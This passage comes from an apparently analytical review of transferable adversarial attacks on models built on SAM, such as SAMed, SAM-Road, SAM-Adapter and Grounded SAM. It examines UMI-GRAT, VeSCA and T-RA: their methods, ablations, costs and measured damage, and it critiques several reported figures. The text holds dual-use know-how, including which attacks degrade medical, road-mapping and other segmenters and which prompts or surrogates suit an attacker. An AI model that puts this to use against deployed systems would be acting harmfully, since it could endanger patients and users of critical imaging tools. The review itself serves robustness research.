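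To draw the final image, the attacker needs random weights that add up to 1. One way to get them is to draw a number for each vertex from an exponential distribution and divide each number by the total. For example, 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 become 0.125, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25. This method samples all parts of a simplex evenly, even an irregular one, because stretching a simplex enlarges all its parts by the same factor. Benton and colleagues had suspected that it might favour some parts of an irregular simplex.

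### Staying within the budget

The objective requires the perturbations to stay within the budget, but the published algorithms have no step that enforces this. For example, a new vertex starts from an image that is already perturbed, so a colour value shifted by +8 at the start could reach +18 after ten steps of size 1.

The shuffled copies are a bigger problem because they can exceed the perturbation budget. If the attacker rearranges the patches of the whole image, as described, a pixel with a value of 120 might receive a value of 200 from elsewhere, when the budget allows at most 130. A tetrahedron with such a vertex would contain visibly scrambled images. The code presumably either clips the copies back to the budget or shuffles only the perturbation, and the search would start from quite different points in the two cases.

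The GitHub repository that Qin and colleagues cite, Seveone's *SAM_VeSCA*, could settle the matter. In February 2026 it had two commits and a note that the code would be tidied up soon.

### What the ablation attributes to the pull

Qin and colleagues tested parts of VeSCA on the shadow detector. The table gives the balanced error rates from this ablation and from their tests of attacks that do not search for a region.

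| Attack | Region search | Shadow error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 1.0 |
| MI-FGSM | no | 3.0 |
| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | no | 5.0 |
| UMI-GRAT | no | 12.0 |
| Older augmentation (DTSI) | yes | 5.2 |
| BSR | yes | 6.0 |
| VeSCA's patch augmentation | yes | 6.3 |
| UMI-GRAT's universal start | yes | 10.8 |
| Pull towards SA-1B | yes | 11.5 |
| Pull and patch augmentation (full VeSCA) | yes | 13.2 |

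The region search adds little unless its starting point resembles natural images. With BSR, it raises the error from 5.0 to 6.0, and replacing BSR with VeSCA's own patch augmentation raises it to 6.3. Adding the pull towards SA-1B to that version more than doubles the error, to 13.2. With the pull in place, the patch augmentation adds 1.7 points.

This makes the pull the most important single part of VeSCA, but it does not show what the pull would achieve alone, because Qin and colleagues did not test a single perturbation computed with the pull and no region search. Such an attack would take ten steps and need very little compute. If it came close to 11.5, the tetrahedra would be largely unnecessary.

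Two comparisons point in different directions. The first suggests that the region search makes much better use of a good start than plain MI-FGSM does. In the ablation by Xia and colleagues, MI-FGSM with the universal start reached an error of only 4.7, while Qin and colleagues reached 10.8 with the same kind of start and the region search. The two groups' figures are not fully comparable, because MI-FGSM without the start gave 4.3 in one study and 3.0 in the other, but the gap between 4.7 and 10.8 is much larger than that discrepancy.

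In the other comparison, UMI-GRAT's gradient-robust loss reached 12.0 from the universal start, more than the region search reached from the same start. VeSCA's lead over UMI-GRAT on shadows therefore seems to come from its stronger pull and its patch augmentation, not from its region search. An obvious next test would be to combine the pull with the gradient-robust loss.

Qin and colleagues also describe the 11.5 row inconsistently, saying in one place that it uses BSR, like the 6.0 row, and in another that it uses only basic MI-FGSM. If it uses BSR, the patch augmentation replaced BSR in the full attack, and the 1.7 points are the patch augmentation's lead over BSR. Otherwise, the 1.7 points are its lead over no augmentation. The ablation covers only one victim model, and its table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs.

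### Comparison with a Gaussian region

The idea of searching for a region is older than VeSCA. *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (2022), three of whose four authors also worked on VeSCA, introduced an attack called ANDA. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the perturbations that an attack passes through, and can then draw many perturbations for the same image from it. A stronger version, which Qin and colleagues call MANDA, combines several such distributions.

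On shadows, ANDA raised the error to 3.3 and MANDA to 4.3, against 13.2 for VeSCA. Most of this gap comes from VeSCA's pull of the image towards SA-1B, which neither Gaussian attack has, rather than from the shape of the region. Without the pull, VeSCA reached 6.3, so the tetrahedra and the patch augmentation together account for at most 2 of the 9 points between MANDA and VeSCA.

Qin and colleagues also measured, for each attack, how much the damage to the victim differed between the centre of the region and five random points in it. VeSCA's gap was smaller than MANDA's on every task. It was mostly below 10%, and the largest was about 11%, on the CHAMELEON camouflage images. They conclude that VeSCA finds a flatter region, where every point works about equally well.

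The test supports this only if the two regions are similar in size. Any attack looks flat if its random points lie close enough to the centre, and Qin and colleagues do not report how far apart the points were. The comparison by Tramèr and colleagues on digit classifiers was more informative because it used perturbations of a fixed size and reported the fraction that fooled each model. Reporting this fraction for SAM and each fine-tuned model would show directly how much of VeSCA's region they share.

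### Reference images and settings

The attacker needs few reference images. Qin and colleagues tried between 20 and 200 random SA-1B images, repeating the test five times for each number. The results stabilised above 40 images and were better than those of the other attacks. This is plausible because the attack uses only the average of the images' features. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so with 40 images it is about 16% of the variation between single images. Nobody has tested whether 40 ordinary photographs from another source would work as well, but this probably matters little to an attacker, since anyone can get SA-1B for research.

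The supplement to the VeSCA paper examines the remaining settings on the shadow images:

| Setting | Value used | Effect on the shadow error |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for the first vertex | 10 | rises, then levels off at 10 |
| Random points per step (H) | not given | highest at 6 |
| Number of simplices (N) | 4 | highest at 4 to 5, then falls slowly |
| Vertices per simplex (M) | 4 | highest at 5, then stable |
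| Volume weight before scaling | 0.1 | highest at 0.1, lower above 10 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that the error falls with more simplices because a larger complex pushes the random points away from SAM's training data. If so, a wider region is not always better, and the pull and the region search partly counteract each other.

The effect of the volume weight is hard to interpret. The error falls when the weight exceeds 10 but rises again at 100, which looks more like random variation than a real optimum. Benton and colleagues used a weight of 0.00000001 and found that accuracy hardly depended on it.

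All these tests measure the victim's error on shadow images, and an attacker who cannot query the victim could not tune the settings this way. The shadow result may therefore be somewhat too good. Qin and colleagues report no such tuning for the other victims, so those results avoid this problem.

### Computing cost

VeSCA needs far more computation than the attacks it is compared with. With six random points per step, each tetrahedron takes 3 × 10 × 6 = 180 gradient computations. Four tetrahedra, plus ten computations for the first vertex, bring the total to 730, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. Qin and colleagues did not give the other attacks a similar amount of computation, for example by running them from many starting points, so some of VeSCA's advantage may come from its extra gradient computations.

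Qin and colleagues report 1.07 seconds per image-iteration for VeSCA, 0.37 for MI-FGSM, and 3.12 for BSR, the slowest attack in their comparison. If an image-iteration is one step on one image, VeSCA's 120 steps for the later vertices take about two minutes per image, while all of MI-FGSM takes about four seconds. However, Xia and colleagues measured 0.32 seconds for all ten steps of MI-FGSM in what Qin and colleagues describe as the same setup, so the 0.37 may also cover a complete attack. The ratio of 1.07 to 0.37 would then greatly understate the difference in running time.

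Qin and colleagues acknowledge that VeSCA takes longer overall, but they note that four graphics cards can compute the four independent tetrahedra in parallel and that speed matters less when testing a model's robustness offline. They computed their perturbations on two Nvidia H800 cards with 80 GB of memory each, because the attacks need a lot of memory. VeSCA is practical for an attacker who wants to alter a few selected images, but one who wants to alter a continuous stream would have good reason to prefer UMI-GRAT, which is barely slower than MI-FGSM.

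## Measured damage to medical, road-mapping, shadow and camouflage models

UMI-GRAT and VeSCA need nothing from the victim model, so an attacker can run either unchanged against any model built on SAM. Xia et al. and Qin et al. tested them on five victims. Four are fine-tuned models, and the fifth, Grounded SAM, uses SAM without further training.

| Victim | Images | Encoder | Adaptation | Attacks tested |
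|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMed | CT slices with organs (Synapse) | ViT-B | LoRA | UMI-GRAT |
| SAM-Road | satellite images with roads (City-scale) | ViT-B | full fine-tuning | UMI-GRAT, VeSCA |
| SAM-Adapter for shadows | photographs (ISTD) | ViT-H | adapters | UMI-GRAT, VeSCA |
| SAM-Adapter for camouflage | photographs (COD10K, CAMO, CHAMELEON) | ViT-H | adapters | UMI-GRAT, VeSCA (not on COD10K) |
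| Grounded SAM | images of 25 object classes (SegInW) | not stated | none | UMI-GRAT, VeSCA |

Both groups used a budget of ε = 10 and computed every perturbation on the public SAM. Xia and colleagues ran all attacks for ten steps of size 2. Qin and colleagues say they follow the same protocol, but they state only the budget for the rival attacks, and their own attack, VeSCA, takes steps of size 1.

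The size of SAM that each group used as the surrogate is less clear. Xia and colleagues ran the CT attacks on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and the other attacks on one with 48 GB, which suggests that they matched the surrogate's size to the victim's and used the small encoder against SAMed. Qin and colleagues don't give the size of the surrogate or the victims.

### CT organs

The attack damaged SAMed more than any other fine-tuned model outside camouflage detection. Xia and colleagues measured the average Dice score over the organs (higher is better) and the average Hausdorff distance between the predicted and true outlines (lower is better).

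| Attack | Dice | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.88 | 20.64 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 58.03 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 74.20 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 65.98 |
| BSR | 25.70 | 94.48 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 111.87 |

SAMed's Dice score of 5.22 under UMI-GRAT means that only about 5% of the predicted organ's pixels fall on the real organ, if the two are the same size. BSR, the best rival attack, left a score about five times as high, 25.70, but that is also too low to be useful to a hospital. An attacker who only wants SAMed to fail would therefore not have needed UMI-GRAT.

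The large Hausdorff distance suggests that the attacked model still marks organs but puts them in the wrong places, at least in some slices. The two measures sometimes rank attacks differently. Combining UMI-GRAT with BSR lowered the Dice score further, to 3.61, but also lowered the Hausdorff distance to 105.31.

Xia and colleagues describe the dataset as 3,779 CT scans, but the Synapse collection has only 30, so 3,779 must be the number of slices. Zhang and Liu, who built SAMed, tested it on 12 of the scans. Xia and colleagues report the same clean score, which suggests that they used the same 12. If so, the result comes from 12 patients, with many slices from each.

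A CT slice has one grey value per pixel, while SAM expects three colour values. If the perturbation changes the three values differently, an attacker cannot store it in an ordinary greyscale CT file and would have to alter the image after the hospital's software has converted it to three values. The published set-up doesn't make clear whether the three values change differently.

### Satellite road maps

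Qin and colleagues attacked SAM-Road, whose developers had retrained the whole encoder on satellite images. In their main results they name the dataset as City-scale, which has 180 images of 20 US cities. But their supplement labels its satellite example SpaceNet, a different road dataset, so it is slightly uncertain which images the result refers to.

| Attack | SAM-Road, recall | Grounded SAM, average precision |
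|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| ANDA | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| ILPD | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| MANDA | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| BSR | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| UMI-GRAT | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| VeSCA | 20.0 | 28.9 |

SAM-Road found about two thirds of the road network on clean images but a fifth after the VeSCA attack. Full fine-tuning did not protect it, even against MI-FGSM, which halved its recall.

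The table may understate the damage because recall ignores false positives. Hetang and colleagues reported an F1 score of 77.23 for SAM-Road on clean images. Together with a recall of 67.9, this implies a precision of about 90%, so about nine in ten of the roads SAM-Road drew were real. If precision stayed at 90% during the attack, the F1 score after VeSCA would be about 33, close to the 31.79 they measured for the same architecture trained without SAM's weights. By this rough estimate, the perturbation cancels almost everything SAM-Road gained from starting with SAM. The loss would be greater if precision also fell.

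### Shadows

Both groups tested their attacks on the shadow version of SAM-Adapter and on two camouflage datasets, so their results can be compared directly. ISTD, the shadow dataset, has 1,870 sets of three images: a scene with a shadow, the correct shadow mask and the same scene without the shadow. In the table, a higher balanced error rate means more damage to shadow detection, and a lower structure measure means more damage on the camouflage datasets.

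| Attack | Shadow error, Xia and colleagues | Shadow error, Qin and colleagues | CAMO structure, Xia and colleagues | CAMO structure, Qin and colleagues | CHAMELEON structure, Xia and colleagues | CHAMELEON structure, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| MI-FGSM | 4.31 | 3.01 | 0.331 | 0.372 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| BSR | 5.20 | 4.99 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.402 | 0.363 |
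| ILPD | 4.40 | 4.60 | 0.310 | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.338 |
| UMI-GRAT | 12.46 | 11.96 | 0.329 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.322 |
| VeSCA | | 13.23 | | 0.316 | | 0.317 |

In shadow detection, VeSCA multiplied the clean error by 13, and UMI-GRAT multiplied it by almost 9 in its original test. The ratios differ partly because the detector in Qin and colleagues' VeSCA test had a lower clean error. The absolute increases were closer, at 12.2 points for VeSCA and 11.0 and 10.9 points for UMI-GRAT in the two studies.

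At the error of 13.2 that VeSCA causes, the detector still classifies 87% of pixels correctly if shadow and lit areas count equally. A program that needs only the rough location of shadows might keep working, but one that needs exact outlines would not.

The clean scores differ even though both groups name the same detector and dataset, so the groups may have used different trained copies of the detector or evaluated it slightly differently.

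### Camouflaged objects

Against the camouflage detector, attacks that use only SAM's encoder worked almost equally well. Xia and colleagues tested three collections: COD10K with 5,066 camouflage images, CAMO with 1,500 and CHAMELEON with 76. On COD10K, the largest, the scores were:

| Attack | Structure measure | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| DMI-FGSM | 0.435 | 0.134 |
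| BSR | 0.414 | 0.146 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.372 | 0.214 |
| PGN | 0.368 | 0.230 |
| ILPD | 0.366 | 0.245 |
| UMI-GRAT | 0.360 | 0.248 |

MI-FGSM, the simpler attack, lowered the structure measure by 0.511, which is 98% of the 0.523 drop from UMI-GRAT. Every attack pushed the detector below 0.45, the score of an empty mask when the object covers a tenth of the image. An empty mask would score as low as 0.36 only if the object covered at least 28% of the image.

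The mean absolute error was 0.134 after DMI-FGSM and 0.248 after UMI-GRAT. If the detector were producing empty masks, the error would be the same after every attack, so after UMI-GRAT it is probably marking a lot of background as animal.

Xia and colleagues write that UMI-GRAT performed best on COD10K and CHAMELEON and about as well as the best rival on CAMO. That description is generous for CHAMELEON, where ILPD lowered the structure measure slightly more (to 0.327, against 0.332 for UMI-GRAT) and UMI-GRAT was stronger only in mean absolute error (0.293, against 0.287 for ILPD).

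VeSCA's lead on camouflage is similarly small. In Qin and colleagues' tests on CAMO, it scored 0.316 and the next best attack, MANDA, scored 0.331. But ILPD scored 0.346 in that study and 0.310 in the other, a difference more than twice VeSCA's lead. The 0.310 is also lower than VeSCA's score. The evidence shows that the encoder attacks work on camouflage images, but it isn't enough to rank the best of them.

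### Grounded SAM

Qin and colleagues tested Grounded SAM on SegInW, which has 2,330 images of 25 object classes, without training it on these classes. VeSCA reduced the average precision from 51.3 to 28.9, a loss of 44%. MI-FGSM reduced it only to 42.1.

One might expect the model with an unchanged encoder to suffer the most, since the attacker has a copy of exactly that encoder. In the white-box tests of Croce and Hein, a perturbation with a budget of 8 left almost nothing of SAM's accuracy. There are several possible reasons why Grounded SAM held up better:

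- The perturbation isn't designed to fool Grounding DINO, the detector that supplies the boxes.
- The victim may have used a different size of SAM from the surrogate, in which case the attacker would not have had the same encoder after all.
- Average precision also depends on finding the right objects, which is mainly the detector's job.

Qin and colleagues cite the HQ-SAM paper as their source for Grounded SAM, so the model they attacked may have used HQ-SAM, a variant of SAM that produces finer masks. They also did not attack the detector and SAM separately, which could be done by giving the detector the clean image and SAM the perturbed one, then swapping them.

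The result is a good test of the explanation behind UMI-GRAT. If the surrogate and victim had the same encoder, Proposition 1 would give a gradient difference of zero, and the gradient-robust loss would have no fine-tuning to compensate for. Yet UMI-GRAT lowered average precision by 18.4 points, while MI-FGSM lowered it by 9.2. Unless the encoders differed in size, UMI-GRAT must have an advantage that does not depend on fine-tuning.

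### What VeSCA's 12.7% means

The abstract of the VeSCA paper states that the attack improves performance by 12.7% over earlier methods. This figure comes from SAM-Road. UMI-GRAT, the second-best attack there, left a recall of 22.964, and VeSCA left 20.045:

$$\frac{22.964-20.045}{22.964}=12.7\%$$

VeSCA lowered recall by 2.9 percentage points more than UMI-GRAT did, not 12.7. Measured from the clean score, recall fell by 44.9 points under UMI-GRAT and 47.9 under VeSCA, so VeSCA's reduction was 6.5% larger.

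The 12.7% improvement is the largest of seven in the same table. Qin and colleagues correctly write "up to 12.7%" in their introduction, but the abstract can be read as reporting an average over all models and datasets.

| Victim and measure | Second-best attack | VeSCA | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-Road, recall | 22.964 (UMI-GRAT) | 20.045 | 12.71% |
| Shadows, balanced error rate | 11.960 (UMI-GRAT) | 13.228 | 10.60% |
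| Grounded SAM, average precision | 32.263 (MANDA) | 28.934 | 10.32% |
| CAMO, structure measure | 0.331 (MANDA) | 0.316 | 4.53% |
| CAMO, mean absolute error | 0.312 (ILPD) | 0.320 | 2.56% |
| CHAMELEON, structure measure | 0.322 (UMI-GRAT) | 0.317 | 1.55% |
| CHAMELEON, mean absolute error | 0.326 (UMI-GRAT) | 0.330 | 1.23% |

The average of the seven is 6.2%. Dividing by the remaining score also exaggerates differences between strong attacks. If one attack left a recall of 2 and another left 1, the second would count as a 50% improvement, although both had made the road map useless.

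### Repeated runs

Both attacks use random numbers, so their results vary from run to run. The table compares the averages Xia and colleagues got from five seeds on a subset of the images (standard deviations in brackets) with the single results on the full sets.

| Attack | CT Dice, full | CT Dice, subset | Shadow error, full | Shadow error, subset | COD10K structure, full | COD10K structure, subset |
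|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 31.35 (1.11) | 4.31 | 3.05 (0.26) | 0.372 | 0.37 (0.004) |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 27.19 (1.00) | 4.39 | 2.53 (0.16) | 0.435 | 0.45 (0.005) |
| PGN | 43.15 | 40.64 (1.23) | 5.16 | 3.05 (0.11) | 0.368 | 0.36 (0.005) |
| BSR | 25.70 | 28.62 (1.41) | 5.20 | 2.58 (0.15) | 0.414 | 0.45 (0.006) |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 28.68 (2.18) | 4.40 | 2.74 (0.15) | 0.366 | 0.35 (0.002) |
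| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 2.01 (0.28) | 12.46 | 10.10 (0.28) | 0.360 | 0.29 (0.01) |

On CT scans and shadows, UMI-GRAT's lead over every rival is many times the spread between seeds.

The choice of images affects the results much more than the seed does. The Dice score under MI-FGSM differs by 9.5 points between the full set and the subset, more than eight times its standard deviation across seeds. On the CT subset, DMI-FGSM replaced BSR as the strongest rival to UMI-GRAT. UMI-GRAT's advantage over ILPD on COD10K grew from 0.006 on the full set to 0.06 on the subset. Xia and colleagues do not report the size of the subset or the clean scores on it, so it is unclear whether its images are easier to attack or harder to segment even without an attack.

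The Hausdorff distance is the least stable measure. On CT scans, it averaged 148.18 for UMI-GRAT, with a standard deviation of 10.20. The standard deviation was 24.88 for UMI-GRAT combined with DMI-FGSM. Small differences in this measure between attacks therefore mean little.

Qin and colleagues repeated their VeSCA runs only in the experiment that varied the number of reference images, and they report no standard deviations for their main results. VeSCA's 1.3-point lead over UMI-GRAT on shadows is several times the seed variation that Xia and colleagues measured for UMI-GRAT, so it is probably real on these images. The small leads on camouflage images could easily be noise.

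### Other medical and satellite models

No published attack of this kind is known on MedSAM, the general medical segmenter. In remote sensing, SAM-Road is the only model known to have been attacked this way. The medical literature is large and may contain a test that was missed, but the current evidence on medical models fine-tuned from SAM comes only from tests of SAMed on 12 scans.

*RobustMedSAM* (2026) reports that on degraded images MedSAM had a Dice score of 0.80 with box prompts but 0.20 with clicks. Box prompts are therefore the better choice for attacks on MedSAM, because its accuracy with clicks has little room to fall.

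The closest adversarial test of a related medical model is on SAM-Med3D, which segments whole 3D scans. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) trained six other 3D networks from scratch on each of four datasets. They computed perturbations on these networks and tested them on SAM-Med3D, which was trained on a large collection of medical scans. Three of the four attacks (FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD for segmentation) changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. The fourth, VAFA, changes the image's frequency components and has no such limit on pixel changes.

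| Dataset | SAM-Med3D, pixel attacks (Dice) | SAM-Med3D, VAFA (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT) | 71.6–73.3 | 65.2–67.4 |
| AbdomenCT-1k (abdominal CT) | 75.5–77.2 | 68.0–71.6 |
| ACDC (heart MRI) | 58.9–63.6 | 43.3–47.0 |
| Hecktor (head and neck tumours) | 34.8–38.3 | 36.3–40.0 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that pixel attacks do not transfer to SAM-Med3D and attribute its robustness to large-scale training. They report no scores for SAM-Med3D on clean images, which makes the results harder to interpret. On BTCV, SAM-Med3D scores nearly the same under pixel attacks whichever network the attacker used, which is consistent with the attacks doing little. VAFA clearly does some damage. On ACDC, it left scores at least 16 points below the best score under a pixel attack, and the clean score is probably at least as high as that best score.

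These attacks provide little evidence about the risk from SAM. None of the six surrogates shares weights with SAM-Med3D, and Malik and colleagues do not say whether SAM-Med3D kept any weights from SAM. None of the attacks used perturbations computed on SAM or on SAM-Med3D itself.

Malik and colleagues tested six separately trained networks on BTCV, the same collection of 30 abdominal scans that SAMed uses. When they transferred PGD perturbations from one network to the others, the others lost an average of 1.3 to 4.4 Dice points, depending on the surrogate. By comparison, MI-FGSM perturbations computed on SAM, with a slightly larger budget, lowered SAMed's score by 41 points.

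The shared encoder weights are the most likely explanation for the tenfold gap. The two experiments also differ in that one uses 3D networks instead of slices, a loss based on the correct labels instead of the feature distance, and no momentum, but none of these differences looks large enough to explain the gap.

### What predicts the damage

The table puts the victim models' scores on a common scale so that they can be compared. It shows how far UMI-GRAT moved each model from its clean score towards the score of a model that marks nothing (0 for Dice score, recall and average precision, 50 for shadow error and 0.45 for structure measure). The last column gives the damage from plain MI-FGSM as a share of the damage from UMI-GRAT.

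| Victim | Images | Encoder | Adaptation | UMI-GRAT's damage | MI-FGSM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-Adapter, camouflage (COD10K) | photographs | ViT-H | adapters | over 100% | 98% |
| SAMed | CT slices | ViT-B | LoRA | 94% | 54% |
| SAM-Road | satellite images | ViT-B | full fine-tuning | 66% | 75% |
| Grounded SAM | 25 object classes | not stated | none | 36% | 50% |
| SAM-Adapter, shadows | photographs | ViT-H | adapters | 23% | 26% |

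Xia and colleagues attribute such differences to distance from SAM's data and task, and Qin and colleagues to distance from its data. The table only partly supports this. Camouflage is at the top in both columns, as expected, but shadows are at the bottom and CT scans are near the top for UMI-GRAT, even though a CT slice looks much less like an ordinary photograph than a picture of a shadow does. MI-FGSM's damage as a share of UMI-GRAT's is also twice as large on CT scans as on shadows.

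If distance matters, it must be mostly the distance between the tasks. SAM outlines objects, and a shadow is not an object in the usual sense. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact, because neither group measured the distance between tasks before the attack. SAM's accuracy on each task without fine-tuning would be a simple measure. It was good on COD10K and very poor on shadows.

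Encoder size does not explain the ranking, because the two ViT-H victims are at the top and bottom of the table and the two ViT-B victims are between them. Size could still have some effect, but the experiments do not separate it from the effect of image type, since both ViT-B victims work on medical or satellite images and both ViT-H victims work on photographs.

The effect of the adaptation method is also unclear. SAMed, which was adapted with LoRA, lost more performance than the fully fine-tuned SAM-Road. LoRA may leave more of SAM's weaknesses intact, or CT scans may be easier to attack than satellite images. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), which tests FGSM and PGD on fine-tuned medical segmenters, cites earlier research in which networks for medical images were more vulnerable than those for natural images. SAMed's vulnerability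 might therefore have little to do with SAM.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, varied the adaptation method while keeping the data fixed, but they tested ordinary image defects instead of attacks. They fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical models based on SAM, in several ways on five segmentation tasks. They then applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur and light reflections, and set five levels of severity by comparing each damaged image with the original.

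Models fine-tuned with LoRA lost 0.048 IoU on average, and fully fine-tuned models lost 0.025. The gap widened with severity. Cui and colleagues conclude that LoRA models degrade nearly twice as much as fully fine-tuned ones, but their results for each task are more mixed, as the next table shows for the general corruptions.

| Task | MedSAM, full | MedSAM, LoRA | SAM-Med2D, full | SAM-Med2D, LoRA |
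|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.106 |
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Optic disc | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Optic cup | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Polyps | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Average | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.051 |

For MedSAM, LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning on three of the five tasks, and the averages were close. Most of the overall gap comes from SAM-Med2D, where LoRA lost more than twice as much as full fine-tuning. The adapter version of SAM-Med2D lost 0.029 on average, more than the fully fine-tuned version and less than the LoRA version.

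The LoRA models also had lower accuracy on clean images in all ten comparisons. For polyps, SAM-Med2D had a clean IoU of 0.628 with LoRA, 0.758 with only the decoder tuned, and 0.826 with full fine-tuning. For SAMed, by contrast, Zhang and Liu found that LoRA improved the Dice score by 14 points over training the decoder alone. They also found that LoRA is sensitive to the training recipe. Cui and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods, so their LoRA models may be fragile partly because they were not well trained.

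Random corruption can change an image visibly without pushing it in any particular direction, whereas an adversarial attack makes a nearly invisible change in the direction that SAM's encoder amplifies most. A model can therefore withstand blur and noise and still fail under UMI-GRAT. Conversely, an encoder that drifts far from SAM during full fine-tuning might resist a perturbation computed on SAM even if it became more sensitive to noise.

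The models from *MedFM-Robust* would still be good for testing how the adaptation method affects attacks, because they cover several methods on the same images and the attacker would need only SAM's public weights. However, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D are themselves fine-tuned from SAM, so each victim model would be two rounds of fine-tuning away from the surrogate.

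## Transfer to other sizes, variants and later releases of SAM

The fine-tuned models that UMI-GRAT and VeSCA attack all started from SAM's weights. An attacker may also target a model less closely tied to the public weights, such as a different size of SAM, a compact model that imitates SAM, or one of Meta's later releases. If perturbations made on SAM still transfer to these models, shared weights cannot be the only reason for the transfer.

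### Between SAM's own sizes

ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H have about 91, 308 and 636 million parameters. Meta trained all three on SA-1B for the same task, but their layers differ in number and width, so they share no weights. Xia and colleagues computed perturbations on each size and applied them to all three. They used 500 SA-1B images and ran SAM in its automatic mode, which segments the whole image without a user's click. The table gives the mean IoU after the attack.

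| Surrogate | Attack | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 5.23 | 24.12 | 34.96 |
| ViT-B | UMI-GRAT | 2.21 | 9.27 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L | MI-FGSM | 21.11 | 4.03 | 25.10 |
| ViT-L | UMI-GRAT | 23.05 | 2.40 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H | MI-FGSM | 29.35 | 24.71 | 6.51 |
| ViT-H | UMI-GRAT | 25.26 | 18.12 | 2.25 |

Both attacks nearly destroy the performance of the model they were computed on. MI-FGSM transfers worst between the smallest and largest encoders, and ViT-L is its best surrogate. For UMI-GRAT, ViT-B is by far the best surrogate and ViT-L the worst. When computed on ViT-L, UMI-GRAT degrades both other sizes less than MI-FGSM does. Xia and colleagues call this a slight reduction and conclude that the choice of surrogate is critical, but they do not explain the pattern.

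Part of UMI-GRAT's success from ViT-B to ViT-H may come from its universal starting perturbation, which Xia and colleagues learned on ViT-H. If they used the same start here, the attack contained information about its victim. A real attacker could do this too, since ViT-H is public, but the result would overstate what ViT-B alone can do. The starting perturbation cannot be the whole explanation, because it should also have helped the attack from ViT-L to ViT-H, where UMI-GRAT did worse than MI-FGSM.

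There is no clear theoretical reason for the gradient-robust loss to help here either, because Proposition 1 does not cover encoders of different depths. The gain from ViT-B is consistent with the Grounded SAM result, where UMI-GRAT also beat MI-FGSM even though there was no fine-tuning to compensate for.

The test has no scores for clean images, so the accuracy lost by a model with a remaining IoU of 35 is unknown. Even an unattacked model would not score 100, because the automatic mode discards masks that SAM rates as unreliable. The comparison between the two attacks does not depend on this baseline. Xia and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for this test, so the gaps of two to four points from ViT-L may be partly due to chance.

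Xia and colleagues do not report attacks in which the surrogate deliberately differs in size from the fine-tuned victim, so their results do not establish whether ViT-B is also the best surrogate against fine-tuned models when the attacker does not know the victim's size.

### Re-engineered variants

In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) tried to hide an object from SAM wherever the user clicks on it. They averaged Attack-SAM's loss, which lowers the mask scores for one click, over a grid of clicks in a rectangle around the object. This sampling-based region attack (S-RA) worked well on the surrogate but transferred poorly, so they added random changes to the image during the attack and called the result the transferable region attack (T-RA).

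T-RA uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Each altered copy of the image x is

$$\mathrm{ST}(x)=\mathrm{iDCT}\left(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\eta)\odot M\right)$$

where η is random noise, iDCT is the inverse transform and M holds a random multiplier between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ for each pattern. With ρ = 0.1, a pattern of strength 50 ends up between 45 and 55. At each step, the attacker computes the update for several altered copies and averages them. Shen and colleagues reason that variants of SAM rely on different frequencies, so a perturbation that survives these changes should work on more of them.

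The tests used 200 images from SA-1B. The score compares the model's masks on the perturbed and clean images for a random click in the rectangle, so an unaffected model scores 100. With a budget of 8, perturbations generated on ViT-B reduced ViT-H's score to 43.95 with Attack-SAM, 40.75 with S-RA and 9.34 with T-RA. T-RA reduced ViT-L's score to 4.40.

The changes to the frequencies probably explain little of this gain. With a budget of 4, S-RA left ViT-H at 43.32, while T-RA with ρ = 0.1 lowered it to 17.70. With ρ = 0.01, which changes no pattern by more than 1%, T-RA still lowered it to 19.32. About 24 points of the 26-point gap between the attacks must therefore come from the added noise, the averaging over copies or some other difference between them.

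Shen and colleagues then applied T-RA's perturbations from ViT-B to four families of SAM variants, which differ in how much of SAM they contain:

| Victim | Connection to SAM | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM (B) | SAM's ViT-B with small added layers | 51.58 | 21.48 | 2.61 | 0.01 |
| HQ-SAM (L) | SAM's ViT-L with small added layers | 69.25 | 36.25 | 22.60 | 31.47 |
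| HQ-SAM (H) | SAM's ViT-H with small added layers | 71.01 | 42.11 | 29.50 | 37.10 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | tiny encoder pre-trained to reproduce SAM's features | 8.06 | 7.92 | 7.75 | 7.13 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | small encoder pre-trained in the same way | 11.80 | 11.50 | 11.62 | 11.38 |
| MobileSAM | small encoder trained to imitate ViT-H | 72.92 | 52.65 | 57.01 | 58.40 |
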